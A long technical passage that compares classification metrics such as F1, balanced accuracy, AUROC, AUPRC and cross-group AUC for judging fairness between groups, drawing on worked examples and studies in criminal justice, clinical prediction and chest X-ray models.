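Collot and colleagues also argue against using F1 and macro F1 to select the automated judges that estimate how often language models violate a policy. If a model's true violation rate is v, the judge's estimate is TPR × v + FPR × (1 − v). The estimated difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is Youden's J.

F1 can rank the wrong judge higher for this purpose. Collot and colleagues compared two judges, and the one with higher balanced accuracy had a lower F1 (0.45 versus 0.47) and a lower macro F1 (0.68 versus 0.71).

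They also simulated 100,000 choices, each among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that best ranked models by violation rate 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulation drew each judge's TPR and FPR at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing. Real judges are rarely that bad, so the differences between metrics may be smaller in practice.

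The argument is strong for comparing violation rates, because J measures exactly what that comparison requires, but it is weaker for decisions about individuals. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with higher balanced accuracy can have lower precision, and that this matters in some applications.

### Rare subgroups within the minority class

Macro F1 averages over classes and gives no extra weight to small groups of people within a class. Suppose that ten of the 100 positive people in group B belong to a smaller subgroup, and that the classifier misses all ten but finds 80 of the other 90. The counts for group B are the same as before, so F1 is still 0.59, macro F1 is still 0.76, and balanced accuracy is also unchanged.

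Bellinger, Corizzo and Japkowicz (2023), in *Performance Estimation bias in Class Imbalance with Minority Subconcepts*, tested how often this kind of failure goes unnoticed. They merged the classes in each of 16 multi-class datasets into a majority and a minority class, and made each successive subgroup of the minority class half the size of the one before. They then trained a classifier on each dataset and compared its overall F1 with its F1 on test sets that contained only one of the minority subgroups.

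Bellinger and colleagues found that, across the datasets, overall F1 had a correlation of 0.96 with F1 on the largest subgroup, but only 0.49 with F1 on the smallest. For balanced accuracy, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.56. Giving each subgroup equal weight in F1 brought the correlations closer together, to 0.82 and 0.64, but this requires knowing who belongs to which subgroup. The study used artificial subgroups and only one type of classifier, so the size of the effect in real populations is uncertain.

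A more recent experiment used real groups. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, trained classifiers to find hate speech against religious groups in a collection of social media comments. Such hate speech made up 1.34% of the collection. The first examples of hate speech used to train each classifier were all directed at Muslims. Silcock and Löwe then used nine methods to choose more comments for people to label, and measured how much hate speech against other religions the resulting classifiers found.

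The method with the highest F1, 0.18, found 37% of the harmful content aimed at religions missing from the first examples. Four other methods had F1 scores that were not significantly lower, but the share they found ranged from 10% to 55%. This is a hard case, as all the classifiers performed poorly, with precision below 0.2. Even so, F1 did not distinguish between classifiers that differed more than fivefold in the share they found.

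### When precision matters to the people flagged

The case for F1 is strongest when a positive label affects the person who receives it. If the classifier in the running example selects people for a fraud investigation, 16% of those it selects in group A are innocent, compared with 53% in group B. Balanced accuracy does not reflect this difference, but F1 is much lower in group B.

A metric based only on error rates can be high even when precision is low, especially when positives are rare. Baygin and colleagues describe a screening model with a balanced accuracy of 0.875 at a prevalence of 1%. It finds 80 of 100 positive cases but also flags 495 negative ones, so its precision is 0.14 and its F1 is 0.24. Anyone deciding how to treat people with a positive result needs to know that most of those results are false positives.

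Li objects that precision is not a property of the model itself, and that a good model need not have high precision. That is a reason not to blame the model for group B's low F1, but the investigations are no less burdensome for the innocent people in group B.

Precision can still be the wrong measure of harm, because it measures how often flags are correct, not how likely an innocent person is to be flagged. In the running example, that likelihood is 10% in both groups. Chouldechova considers a sentencing policy that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the gap in average penalty between two groups is then the difference in their FPRs multiplied by the range between the minimum and maximum penalties. With COMPAS's original error rates, the average penalty for Black defendants who do not reoffend would exceed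 that for white defendants who do not reoffend by 21% of that range, although precision is similar for the two groups.

Which error matters most depends on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that missed positives may matter most in a screening test that only leads to a second look, and false positives in detention decisions, where each one means holding someone who would not have offended.

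F1 fixes the balance between precision and recall regardless of how serious each kind of error is. Baygin and colleagues compared five ways of setting a threshold when a missed positive is given 20 times the weight of a false alarm. The threshold chosen to maximize F1 had the highest weighted error of the five, 473.5 per 1,000 cases, compared with 274 for a threshold chosen to find at least 95% of positives. Reporting precision and recall separately for each group avoids this problem. An F1 of 0.59 can mean a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.80, as in group B, or a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.47, where most people flagged are positive but the classifier misses more than half of the positives.

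## AUROC within a group, and the AUPRC alternative

Precision, recall and F1 describe a classifier at one threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, covers every threshold, so it measures how well the score ranks people. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. At a very high threshold the classifier flags no one, and both rates are 0. As the threshold falls, the classifier flags more people and both rates rise towards 1. Random scores give a diagonal line and an area of 0.5. A score that ranks every positive case above every negative one gives an area of 1.

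The area also equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative case, with ties counting half. Clinical researchers call this the c-statistic, short for concordance statistic. Suppose two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three negative cases score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. The area under the curve is the same number because the curve moves one step to the right each time the falling threshold passes a negative case. Its height at that step is the share of positive cases that score higher than that negative case.

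### Why prevalence alone leaves AUROC unchanged

Write S₊ for the score of a random positive case and S₋ for the score of a random negative case. Then

AUROC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ × P(S₊ = S₋).

AUROC compares a randomly drawn positive case with a randomly drawn negative one, however many there are of each, so it depends on how scores are distributed within each label and not on p. For example, adding nine copies of every negative case multiplies both the correctly ordered pairs and the total number of pairs by ten, which leaves AUROC unchanged.

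Under label shift, a score that ignores group membership therefore has the same AUROC in every group. The running example fixes only one point on the ROC curve, an FPR of 0.10 and a TPR of 0.80, so calculating its AUROC requires an assumption about the other thresholds. Suppose the scores of positives and negatives are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. For 80% of positives and 10% of negatives to score above the same threshold, the two means must be 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 standard deviations apart. In those units, the difference between a random positive score and a random negative one has a mean of 2.12 and a standard deviation of √2, so it is above zero with probability 0.93. This probability is the AUROC, and it is the same in both groups, although their F1 scores are 23 points apart.

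Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, checked this by simulation. For three classifiers of different quality, they drew 10,000 cases from normal distributions like these, with one, nine or 99 negatives for each positive, and repeated each draw 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUROC was the same at all three ratios. Li varied prevalence across 156 simulated scenarios and found that AUROC's values and its ranking of models changed less than those of any of the other 17 metrics tested.

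### The charge that AUROC is inflated

Many researchers nevertheless distrust AUROC when positives are rare. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, warns that the ROC curve can mislead under class imbalance. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a classifier can produce many false positives and still have a low FPR when negatives are very numerous. Both suggest the precision–recall curve instead, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under this curve is the AUPRC.

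Richardson and colleagues trace the distrust to an aside in a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, who offered this intuition but did not test it. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched more than 1.5 million papers, using language models for part of the screening. They found 424 that described AUPRC as better than AUROC for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

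AUROC can indeed be high when most of the people flagged are false positives, as in group B, where it is 0.93. Richardson and colleagues found that precision at the same point on one ROC curve was 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC because its method must limit false positives as a share of all detections.

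This does not mean that imbalance inflates AUROC. A classifier that ranks 93% of pairs correctly at a prevalence of 40% still does so at 1%. Van Calster and colleagues argue that AUROC is not misleading, because it is meant to measure how well a model separates positives from negatives, not the consequences of errors. They add that no AUROC, however high, shows that a model is useful, whether or not the classes are balanced.

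In some simulations, AUROC has seemed to rise as positives become rarer. Richardson and colleagues attribute this to the kind of negatives added. They tested a model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to its target. Adding or removing random negatives left the model's AUROC unchanged. When they added copies of the lowest-scoring negative, AUROC rose and AUPRC stayed the same. If 900 negatives who all scored below every positive joined group B, its AUROC would rise from 0.93 to 0.97. The classifier would be no better at telling the original members apart, but half of the group's negatives would now be trivially easy to distinguish from the positives.

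### Case mix

The easy negatives change the group's case mix, which is the proportion of easy and hard, or low-risk and high-risk, cases in it. AUROC depends on case mix even when prevalence is the same and every predicted risk is correct. For example, two groups of 1,000 people, C and D, could both have perfectly calibrated scores and a prevalence of 30%. In group C, half the people have a risk of 0.1 and half have a risk of 0.5. In group D, half have a risk of 0.2 and half have a risk of 0.4.

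| | Positives at lower risk | Negatives at lower risk | Positives at higher risk | Negatives at higher risk | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group C | 50 | 450 | 250 | 250 | 0.74 |
| Group D | 100 | 400 | 200 | 300 | 0.62 |

For a calibrated score, the spread of risks determines AUROC completely. Take two random members of a group with risks r and s, where r is higher. The chance that the person at higher risk is positive and the other negative is r × (1 − s), and the chance of the reverse is s × (1 − r). These differ by r − s, so the further apart two people's risks are, the more often the score ranks them correctly. Averaging over all pairs gives

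AUROC = ½ + spread ÷ [4p × (1 − p)],

where the spread is the average difference in risk between two random members. It is 0.2 in group C and 0.1 in group D, which accounts for the whole 12-point gap.

Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) simulated this effect in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*. Their model had a c-statistic of 0.92 in the population it came from. In a new population where the predictor varied a quarter less but had the same effect on risk, the c-statistic fell to 0.88, although the model was as valid as before.

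Differences in case mix can also hide a model's poor fit. In another of their simulations, the new patients varied 50% more, but the predictor's effect was a third weaker than the model assumed. The c-statistic stayed at 0.92, but it would have been 0.96 if the predicted risks had been right. Equal AUROCs in two groups are therefore weak evidence that a model fits both.

Nieboer and colleagues separate the two influences with a benchmark called the model-based c-statistic. They replace each patient's observed outcome with outcomes simulated from the model's predicted risk, then compute the c-statistic as usual. The result is the value to expect in that population if the predictions are correct. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* explains that this value depends only on the model's coefficients and the patients' characteristics,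 because the calculation uses no observed outcomes.

Nieboer and colleagues applied the benchmark to a model that predicts death within six months of a traumatic brain injury. They developed the model on one trial, where its c-statistic was 0.71, and tested it on 14 other studies, where the c-statistic ranged from 0.64 to 0.85. In the SLIN study, the c-statistic was 0.68 and the benchmark was 0.69, so the drop from 0.71 came mainly from less varied patients. In HIT II, the c-statistic was 0.69 but the benchmark was 0.77, so the model itself fitted those patients poorly.

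A fairness evaluator can compare each group's AUROC with its own benchmark in the same way, but agreement between the two does not prove that the groups are equally well served. Suppose that half of group D's members have a true risk of 0.1 and half have a true risk of 0.5, as in group C, but that the classifier has poorer data and puts a quarter of each half in the wrong band. The share of positives is then 0.2 in one band and 0.4 in the other. The score is still calibrated, and AUROC and the benchmark are both 0.62, yet better data would raise AUROC to 0.74. Pfohl and colleagues make the general point that calibration is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be the best possible.

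### Case mix in real groups

*Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* examined two opioid prediction models that had higher AUROCs for Black patients than for white patients, though the difference was statistically significant for only one model. The Black patients varied more in predicted risk, other illnesses and socioeconomic disadvantage. When the researchers selected white patients who matched the Black patients on such characteristics, the AUROC for white patients rose to about the same level. Much of the original gap therefore reflected who was in each group rather than the models serving Black patients better.

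Age produces some of the largest gaps between overall and within-group AUROC. *Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio Approach the Discrimination of Fifty-Four Model Inputs* reports an AUROC of 0.89 for a model of high blood pressure in Chile, but only 0.74 to 0.76 within each of three age bands. The overall figure includes many pairs of an older person with hypertension and a younger one without it, which age alone ranks correctly. Comparing people only within the same band removes those pairs, so the researchers do not treat the lower figures as a loss of validity.

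*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of deaths among intensive-care patients, treats a similar drop as a warning. Its fairness audit flagged patients aged 80 or over because their AUROC was 0.853, more than 0.03 below the overall 0.897. Patients aged 18 to 49 had an AUROC of 0.955. The older patients may get worse predictions, but a rule that compares a group with the whole population can flag them even if they don't. A model-based benchmark for each age band would help show whether their predictions are worse.

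Prevalence and case mix often vary together, so an effect of case mix on AUROC can look like an effect of prevalence. In *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026), AUROC falls from 0.93 for patients under 40 to 0.87 for those aged 85 or over. Across most of the study's subgroups, the correlation between AUROC and the rate of the predicted events is −0.78. This is consistent with the proof that prevalence alone has no effect on AUROC, because older patients differ from younger patients with the same outcome. The pattern with case mix is not always this clear. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, a review of cardiovascular risk models, found that c-statistics for women were highest in studies with a wide case mix, but found no such trend for men.

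### Comparing groups by AUPRC

AUPRC depends directly on prevalence because precision does. Researchers usually estimate it with average precision, which is the mean of the precision values computed at the score of each positive case. A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1 at any prevalence, while random scores have one equal to the prevalence. The running example, with the same normal distributions as before, gives the following values.

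| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| AUPRC | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| AUPRC of random scores | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| AUPRC minus random | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| AUPRC divided by random | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| Share of the distance from random to perfect | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The 20-point gap in AUPRC comes entirely from prevalence, and adjusting for the random baseline does not remove it. Subtracting the baseline or dividing by it puts group B ahead, while measuring the share of the possible improvement over the baseline puts group A ahead. Richardson and colleagues tried all three adjustments in their simulations, and none made AUPRC comparable across prevalences. The effect of prevalence depends on the shape of each classifier's curve, so no single correction works for all classifiers.

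Another proposal, by Flach and Kull, is to rescale precision and recall before computing the area. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, includes this "precision-recall-gain" measure but warns that it is often undefined for small samples with strong class imbalance. Both conditions are common in minority groups.

Some fairness studies still compare groups by AUPRC. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) evaluates chest X-ray models by the largest difference in AUPRC between subgroups. It argues that a fair model should perform equally well on all demographic groups, because there is no evidence that X-rays from some groups are harder to classify. But even when the images are equally easy to classify, AUPRC is higher for a group in which the disease is more common, and a developer who tried to close that gap might have to make the model worse for that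 group.

As with F1, an evaluator can remove the effect of prevalence by recalculating precision for both groups at the same prevalence. At 10% prevalence, AUPRC in the running example is 0.71 in both groups.

### Choosing a model by AUPRC

McDermott and colleagues study a different use of AUPRC, in which developers pool all groups and choose the model with the highest overall value. Their first theorem writes both areas as averages over the positive cases. Let t be the score of a positive case, and let flagged(t) be the share of all cases that score above t. Then

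AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t),

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of [FPR(t) ÷ flagged(t)].

The formula for AUROC restates the pairwise definition, since FPR(t) is the share of negatives that outrank a positive with score t. The formula for AUPRC holds because (1 − p) × FPR ÷ flagged is the share of flagged cases that are negative, which equals one minus precision. Dividing by the flagged share gives extra weight to false positives near the top of the ranking, because the classifier has flagged few people at that point.

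Their second theorem applies this to single ranking mistakes, in which a negative case is ranked immediately above a positive one. Correcting a mistake swaps the two cases. This puts one more pair in the right order, so AUROC rises by 1 ÷ (positives × negatives) wherever the mistake occurs in the ranking. According to the theorem, AUPRC rises more when the corrected mistake is at a higher score.

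In average precision, moving the mth positive from the top up one place from rank k, past a negative, raises its precision from m ÷ k to m ÷ (k − 1). Suppose a group has 100 positives and 900 negatives, with one positive at rank 10 (m = 8) and another at rank 100 (m = 50). Moving the first up one place raises average precision about 18 times as much as moving the second, while AUROC rises by 1/90,000 either way.

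The theorem needs a small qualification, because correcting a lower mistake can add more to average precision than correcting a higher one if precision rises steeply further down the ranking. For example, if ten cases are ranked from the top as four negatives, four positives, one negative and one positive, correcting the lower mistake adds slightly more. A reasonable classifier seldom ranks cases like this, since its precision is normally highest at the top.

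The third theorem concerns two groups and assumes that the score is calibrated in the one with rarer positives. As that group's prevalence tends to zero while the other group stays the same, the probability that the correction that raises AUPRC most involves only members of the other group tends to 1. This happens because a calibrated score can give few high values in a group with few positives. At a prevalence of 1%, for example, at most 2% of the group can score above 0.5, because otherwise the scores would imply more positives than the group has. The top of the pooled ranking, where corrections count most, therefore fills up with members of the other group.

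The theorem alone does not establish McDermott and colleagues' conclusion that evaluators should not use AUPRC where fairness between groups matters. It describes a limit and gives no prevalence at which the effect becomes serious. It also concerns the single best correction, whereas training changes many scores at once. McDermott and colleagues list the calibration requirement among the theorem's main limitations.

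### The experiments on AUPRC and group gaps

Their synthetic experiments used two equally large groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and an initial AUROC of about 0.85. In one version, they corrected one ranking mistake at each of 50 steps, choosing the correction that most improved either AUROC or AUPRC. In a more realistic version, they repeatedly shuffled nearby scores at random and kept the best of a few shuffles, so a step could also make the ranking worse for some people.

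Optimizing AUROC improved the ranking in both groups together. Optimizing AUPRC improved it mainly in the group with more positives, and in the shuffling experiment the other group's AUROC fell. The groups were small, with 200 people each in the correction experiment and 100 each in the shuffling experiment. At 1% prevalence, a group would have about two positives in the correction experiment and one in the shuffling experiment, so the lower-prevalence results rest on very few cases, although the researchers averaged over 20 random datasets.

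McDermott and colleagues ran their tests on real data using Adult, COMPAS, LSAC (predicting who will pass the bar exam) and MIMIC (predicting deaths in intensive care). In each dataset, they compared groups by sex and by race, after removing members of the larger group until both were the same size.

| Dataset and attribute | Higher prevalence | Lower prevalence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 30.1% | 10.7% | 2.81 |
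| Adult, race | 24.6% | 12.2% | 2.02 |
| MIMIC, race | 13.9% | 9.3% | 1.49 |
| COMPAS, sex | 52.0% | 39.4% | 1.32 |
| COMPAS, race | 55.4% | 42.3% | 1.31 |
| LSAC, race | 96.5% | 77.2% | 1.25 |
| MIMIC, sex | 12.5% | 11.9% | 1.05 |
| LSAC, sex | 96.0% | 95.0% | 1.01 |

For each row they trained many models with different settings and different weights on the two groups. They then measured how overall AUPRC and overall AUROC each correlated, across models, with the AUROC gap in favour of the higher-prevalence group. If AUPRC favours that group, its correlation with the gap should be more positive than overall AUROC's.

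The results were mixed where the prevalence ratio was low, but where it was higher, AUPRC had the more positive correlation, as predicted. Across the eight rows, the difference between the two correlations grew with the disparity in prevalence (rank correlation 0.905, p = 0.002). This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but the eight rows come from only four datasets and are not fully independent. The correlations also don't measure how much ranking quality the lower-prevalence group would lose if a developer chose models by AUPRC. The largest prevalence ratio was 2.81, compared with 5 in the synthetic experiments, which McDermott and colleagues suggest as a reason the effect was mild.

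### When only the top-scored cases matter

The best argument for AUPRC applies to decisions that act only on the cases with the highest scores. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated classifiers that differed in how well they ranked cases at the very top. Richardson and colleagues repeated two of these simulations. The score distributions give both classifiers an AUROC of exactly 0.80, but at an FPR of 1% one finds 32% of the positives and the other only 4%. If positives are rare and each flag leads to an expensive investigation, this is a large difference that AUROC does not show.

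*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) deals with an extreme form of this problem in detecting a rare heart condition. With 471 negatives for every positive, a detector that finds 80% of the positives needs an FPR below 0.17% for most of its alarms to be correct. That FPR range contributes at most 0.0017 to AUROC, so a detector's performance there barely affects the score. The study selects its models by average precision and also reports AUROC as a summary that does not depend on the base rate.

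*Beyond Churn* (2026) predicts when bank clients will move their money elsewhere. Staff have time to review only the clients with the highest scores, so the study emphasizes AUPRC, precision among the top 1% and the share of all outflows found in the top 5%. The last two measure the choice of whom to review more directly than AUPRC, which also averages over thresholds the bank would never use.

Richardson and colleagues recommend partial AUROC for such cases, which covers only the part of the curve up to a chosen FPR, such as 0.1. It distinguishes between the two classifiers with an AUROC of 0.80 and, like the full AUROC, does not vary with prevalence. *PSA: Consider alternatives to AUROC*, a forum post about detecting misaligned behaviour in AI systems, recommends that researchers use a simpler measure, the TPR at FPRs of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05.

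Van Calster and colleagues object that partial AUROC has no basis in decision theory, because the highest tolerable FPR depends on prevalence and the TPR. They also criticize AUPRC for mixing ranking quality with an unstated judgement about costs. Flores and colleagues prefer a version of the Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome) that is restricted to thresholds corresponding to plausible costs.

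McDermott and colleagues accept AUPRC where false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when chemists choose a few molecules for costly laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC when several groups compete for limited help, even though only the highest scores lead to action. AUROC avoids AUPRC's bias toward the higher-prevalence group, but it gives no extra weight to the scores that determine who gets help.

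Evaluators can instead examine the selected people in each group separately. If a programme in the running example could help only the 225 people with the highest scores, about 174 would come from group A and 51 from group B. The selection would include 42% of the positives in each group, with a precision of 0.97 in group A and 0.82 in group B.

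## Equal AUROC with unequal errors at a shared threshold

AUROC within each group is a poor guide to the effects of a shared threshold, because it depends only on how members of that group rank against each other. For example, a programme that helps the 225 people with the highest scores applies one threshold to both groups. If every score in one group is too high by the same amount, the group's ranking and AUROC stay the same, but more of its members cross the threshold.

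### A shift in one group's scores

If scores in the running example are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the mean is 0 for negatives and 2.12 for positives, and the shared threshold is 1.28. Suppose a data fault adds half a standard deviation to every score in group B.

| | Group A | Group B before the shift | Group B after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
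| FPR | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| False positives | 60 | 90 | 196 |
| True positives | 320 | 80 | 91 |

Adding 0.5 standard deviations to every score in group B reduces the threshold's distance above the negatives' mean score from 1.28 standard deviations to 0.78. The classifier then finds 11 more positives in group B but raises 106 more false alarms. AUROC stays at 0.93 because the shift does not change anyone's rank within the group.

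Evaluators can separate ranking from the effect of the threshold by measuring the TPR first with a separate threshold for each group and then with one threshold for everyone. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) reports both at a specificity of 95%. In the shifted example, separate thresholds give a TPR of 68% in both groups, while a single threshold with an overall specificity of 95% gives 55% in group A and 74% in group B.

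A limit on the AUROC gap does not detect this problem. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before deployment, allows an AUROC gap of up to 0.05 between demographic groups and a calibration error of up to 0.10 in each group. Suppose both groups had a prevalence of 10% and calibrated scores, and the same shift then raised one group's scores on the log-odds scale. The AUROC gap would be zero. The average predicted risk in the shifted group would rise from 10% to about 16%, so its calibration error would be about 0.06. The classifier would meet both limits even though its FPR was more than twice as high in the shifted group as in the other.

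### Ranking people across groups

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed a measure called xAUC, for cross-group AUC, that does respond to a shift. It is the probability that a random positive member of one group scores above a random negative member of the other:

xAUC(A, B) = P(a positive in A scores above a negative in B).

Each pair of groups has two xAUCs. In the running example, both are 0.93 before the shift. After it, the average positive in group A scores only 1.62 above the average negative in group B, and the same calculation as before, which divides this difference by √2, gives an xAUC of 0.87. The average positive in group B scores 2.62 above the average negative in group A, which gives an xAUC of 0.97. A positive in group A is therefore more likely to rank below a negative in group B than a positive in group B is to rank below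 a negative in group A.

Kallus and Zhou trained logistic regression models on four datasets. In the table, each group's xAUC compares its positives with the other group's negatives.

| Dataset | Positive label | Groups | AUROC | xAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Does not reoffend | Black / white | 0.737 / 0.701 | 0.604 / 0.813 |
| Framingham | Develops heart disease | Men / women | 0.768 / 0.768 | 0.795 / 0.737 |
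| German credit | Repays | Under 25 / older | 0.726 / 0.788 | 0.708 / 0.802 |
| Adult | High income | Black / white | 0.923 / 0.898 | 0.865 / 0.944 |

In the COMPAS data, AUROC is slightly higher for Black defendants, but their xAUC, which Kallus and Zhou use to measure ranking across races, is 21 points lower. The model gave a Black defendant who did not reoffend a lower risk score than a white defendant who did in only 60% of pairs. With the races reversed, it ranked 81% of pairs correctly. Northpointe had cited similar AUROCs within each race as evidence that its tool was fair, but those AUROCs do not measure how the tool ranks defendants of different races against each other. In the Framingham heart data, AUROC is identical for men and women, but the xAUCs differ by about six points.

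An xAUC gap does not prove unfairness either. Kallus and Zhou's COMPAS model was well calibrated in both groups despite the gap. They caution that when base rates differ, calling the gap unfair assumes that people with the same outcome should face the same risk of being misranked, regardless of group.

xAUC can also miss a shift. If a classifier separates the classes so well that even the shifted group's negatives score below everyone's positives, every AUROC and xAUC equals 1, although a threshold chosen for one group may still cause errors in the other. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore also compare positives with positives. Their "average equality gap" is one half minus the probability that a random positive from outside the group outscores a random positive inside it. It is zero when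 neither tends to score higher, and 0.14 for group B after the shift. A group whose scores are more spread out around the same centre can still escape all of these measures.

An early clinical application came from Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. They warned that comparing AUROC across groups can mislead because it ignores how one group's positives rank against other groups' negatives. To handle more than two groups, they compared each group's positives with the combined negatives of all other groups, and its negatives with the others' combined positives. They trained models for 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute, and found differences in both cross-group ranking and AUROC.

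Their model of hospital readmission within 30 days had an AUROC of 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for white patients and 0.78 for Asian patients. A shift in a group's scores cannot explain these gaps, because it leaves the group's AUROC unchanged. Average predicted risk was within one percentage point of the observed rate in every group, even though the model ranked patients better in some groups than in others. The AUROC for Black patients is uncertain because the test set would have included only about 45 of their readmissions.

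### Pooled AUROC

Many evaluations also report a single AUROC pooled across groups. It is a weighted average over four kinds of positive-negative pair, two within groups and two between them. Each kind's weight is the positive's group's share of all positives multiplied by the negative's group's share of all negatives. In the running example, group A has 80% of the positives and 40% of the negatives, so pairs within group A have a weight of 0.32.

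| Positive from | Negative from | Share of pairs | No shift | Group B shifted up | Group A shifted up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 32% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| B | B | 12% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| A | B | 48% | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| B | A | 8% | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| **Pooled** | | 100% | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Shifting group A's scores up by half a standard deviation raises pooled AUROC above the AUROC of either group. Group A has the higher prevalence, so pairs of a positive from A and a negative from B are six times as common as the reverse, and the shift causes more of them to be ranked correctly. In the extreme case, a score that depends only on group membership, high for A and low for B, has an AUROC of 0.50 within each group and a pooled AUROC of 0.70.

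Scores that reflect which group a person belongs to can therefore raise pooled AUROC. Such scores can help find positives in the whole population, but a high pooled AUROC does not mean that the model can tell positives from negatives within either group. The Chilean model of high blood pressure likewise had a much higher AUROC overall than within each age band.

Some measures meant to detect bias mix these pairs too. Pinned AUC combines comments that mention one identity group with an equal number drawn from the whole dataset, then computes a single AUROC. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) tests it on a toxic-comment classifier that tended to give high scores to non-toxic comments containing the word "gay". Half of the 1,514 test comments with that word were toxic. Removing half of the non-toxic ones raised pinned AUC from 0.87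 to 0.91, although the classifier was the same.

The removal cut the pairs that the classifier misranked most often from about 25% to 17% of all pairs. In these pairs, a non-toxic comment containing "gay" had to rank below a toxic comment from the wider dataset. Borkan and colleagues recommend reporting each kind of pair separately, which prevents one kind from diluting another.

### Race gaps in chest X-ray models

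Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested how often real gaps appear at the threshold but not in the ranking. They studied 133 models, using 702,206 images from ten public datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal images. Glocker and colleagues had observed such gaps in a single chest X-ray model.

The researchers built the models on 13 public encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. For each encoder and medical finding, they fitted a logistic regression to those numbers. They gave each model one threshold for all groups and hospitals, set so that the model caught 80% of the positive images in a validation set.

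They defined each gap as the highest group value minus the lowest. This difference is above zero even when groups differ only by chance, so they redrew the test patients at random 1,000 times, each with all of their images, to see how large a gap chance would produce. They also corrected for the number of models they tested.

Two American hospitals recorded race, one in the MIMIC-CXR dataset and one in CheXpert. For each hospital, the table gives the results of the 117 chest X-ray models.

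| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race gap in AUROC | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant race gap in TPR | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant race gap in FPR | 107 | 54 |
| Median AUROC gap | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median AUROC gap expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Median FPR gap | 0.118 | 0.059 |
| Median FPR gap expected by chance | 0.038 | 0.029 |

In MIMIC-CXR, the typical model raised 12 more false alarms per 100 negative X-rays in the race group with the highest FPR than in the group with the lowest. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined patients from both hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant race gap in AUROC. All the Hispanic test patients came from MIMIC-CXR and most of the Asian patients came from CheXpert, so a race gap in the combined data can be a gap between hospitals. When hospital, X-ray beam direction and age band were all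 held fixed, 88 models still had a significant race gap in FPR, but none had a significant gap in AUROC.

A shift in scores should raise or lower the FPR and the TPR together. In MIMIC-CXR, the group with the lowest FPR also had the lowest TPR in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the median FPR was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for white patients, and the median TPRs were 50% and 70%. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, both pairs of rates would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.79, with white patients' scores about half a standard deviation higher, much as in the worked example. The evidence is weaker in CheXpert, where one group had both the lowest FPR and the lowest TPR in 48 models, compared with 39 expected by chance.

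The results for sex were similar but less uniform. Four of five chest X-ray datasets had significant FPR gaps, but only PadChest had significant AUROC gaps, in 8 of 54 models. Seven of those eight models detected an enlarged heart and had a higher AUROC for women than for men.

Age was different because ranking quality also often varied between age groups. Within hospitals, the age gap was significant in AUROC for 64 of the 117 models and in FPR for 116. Insurance gaps were about as common, significant in AUROC for 59 models and in FPR for 116, but patients with different insurance also differ in age. People aged 60 or over supplied 81% of the X-rays from patients on Medicare, compared with 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance. Within age bands, no model had a significant insurance gap in AUROC, and only 18 had one in FPR.

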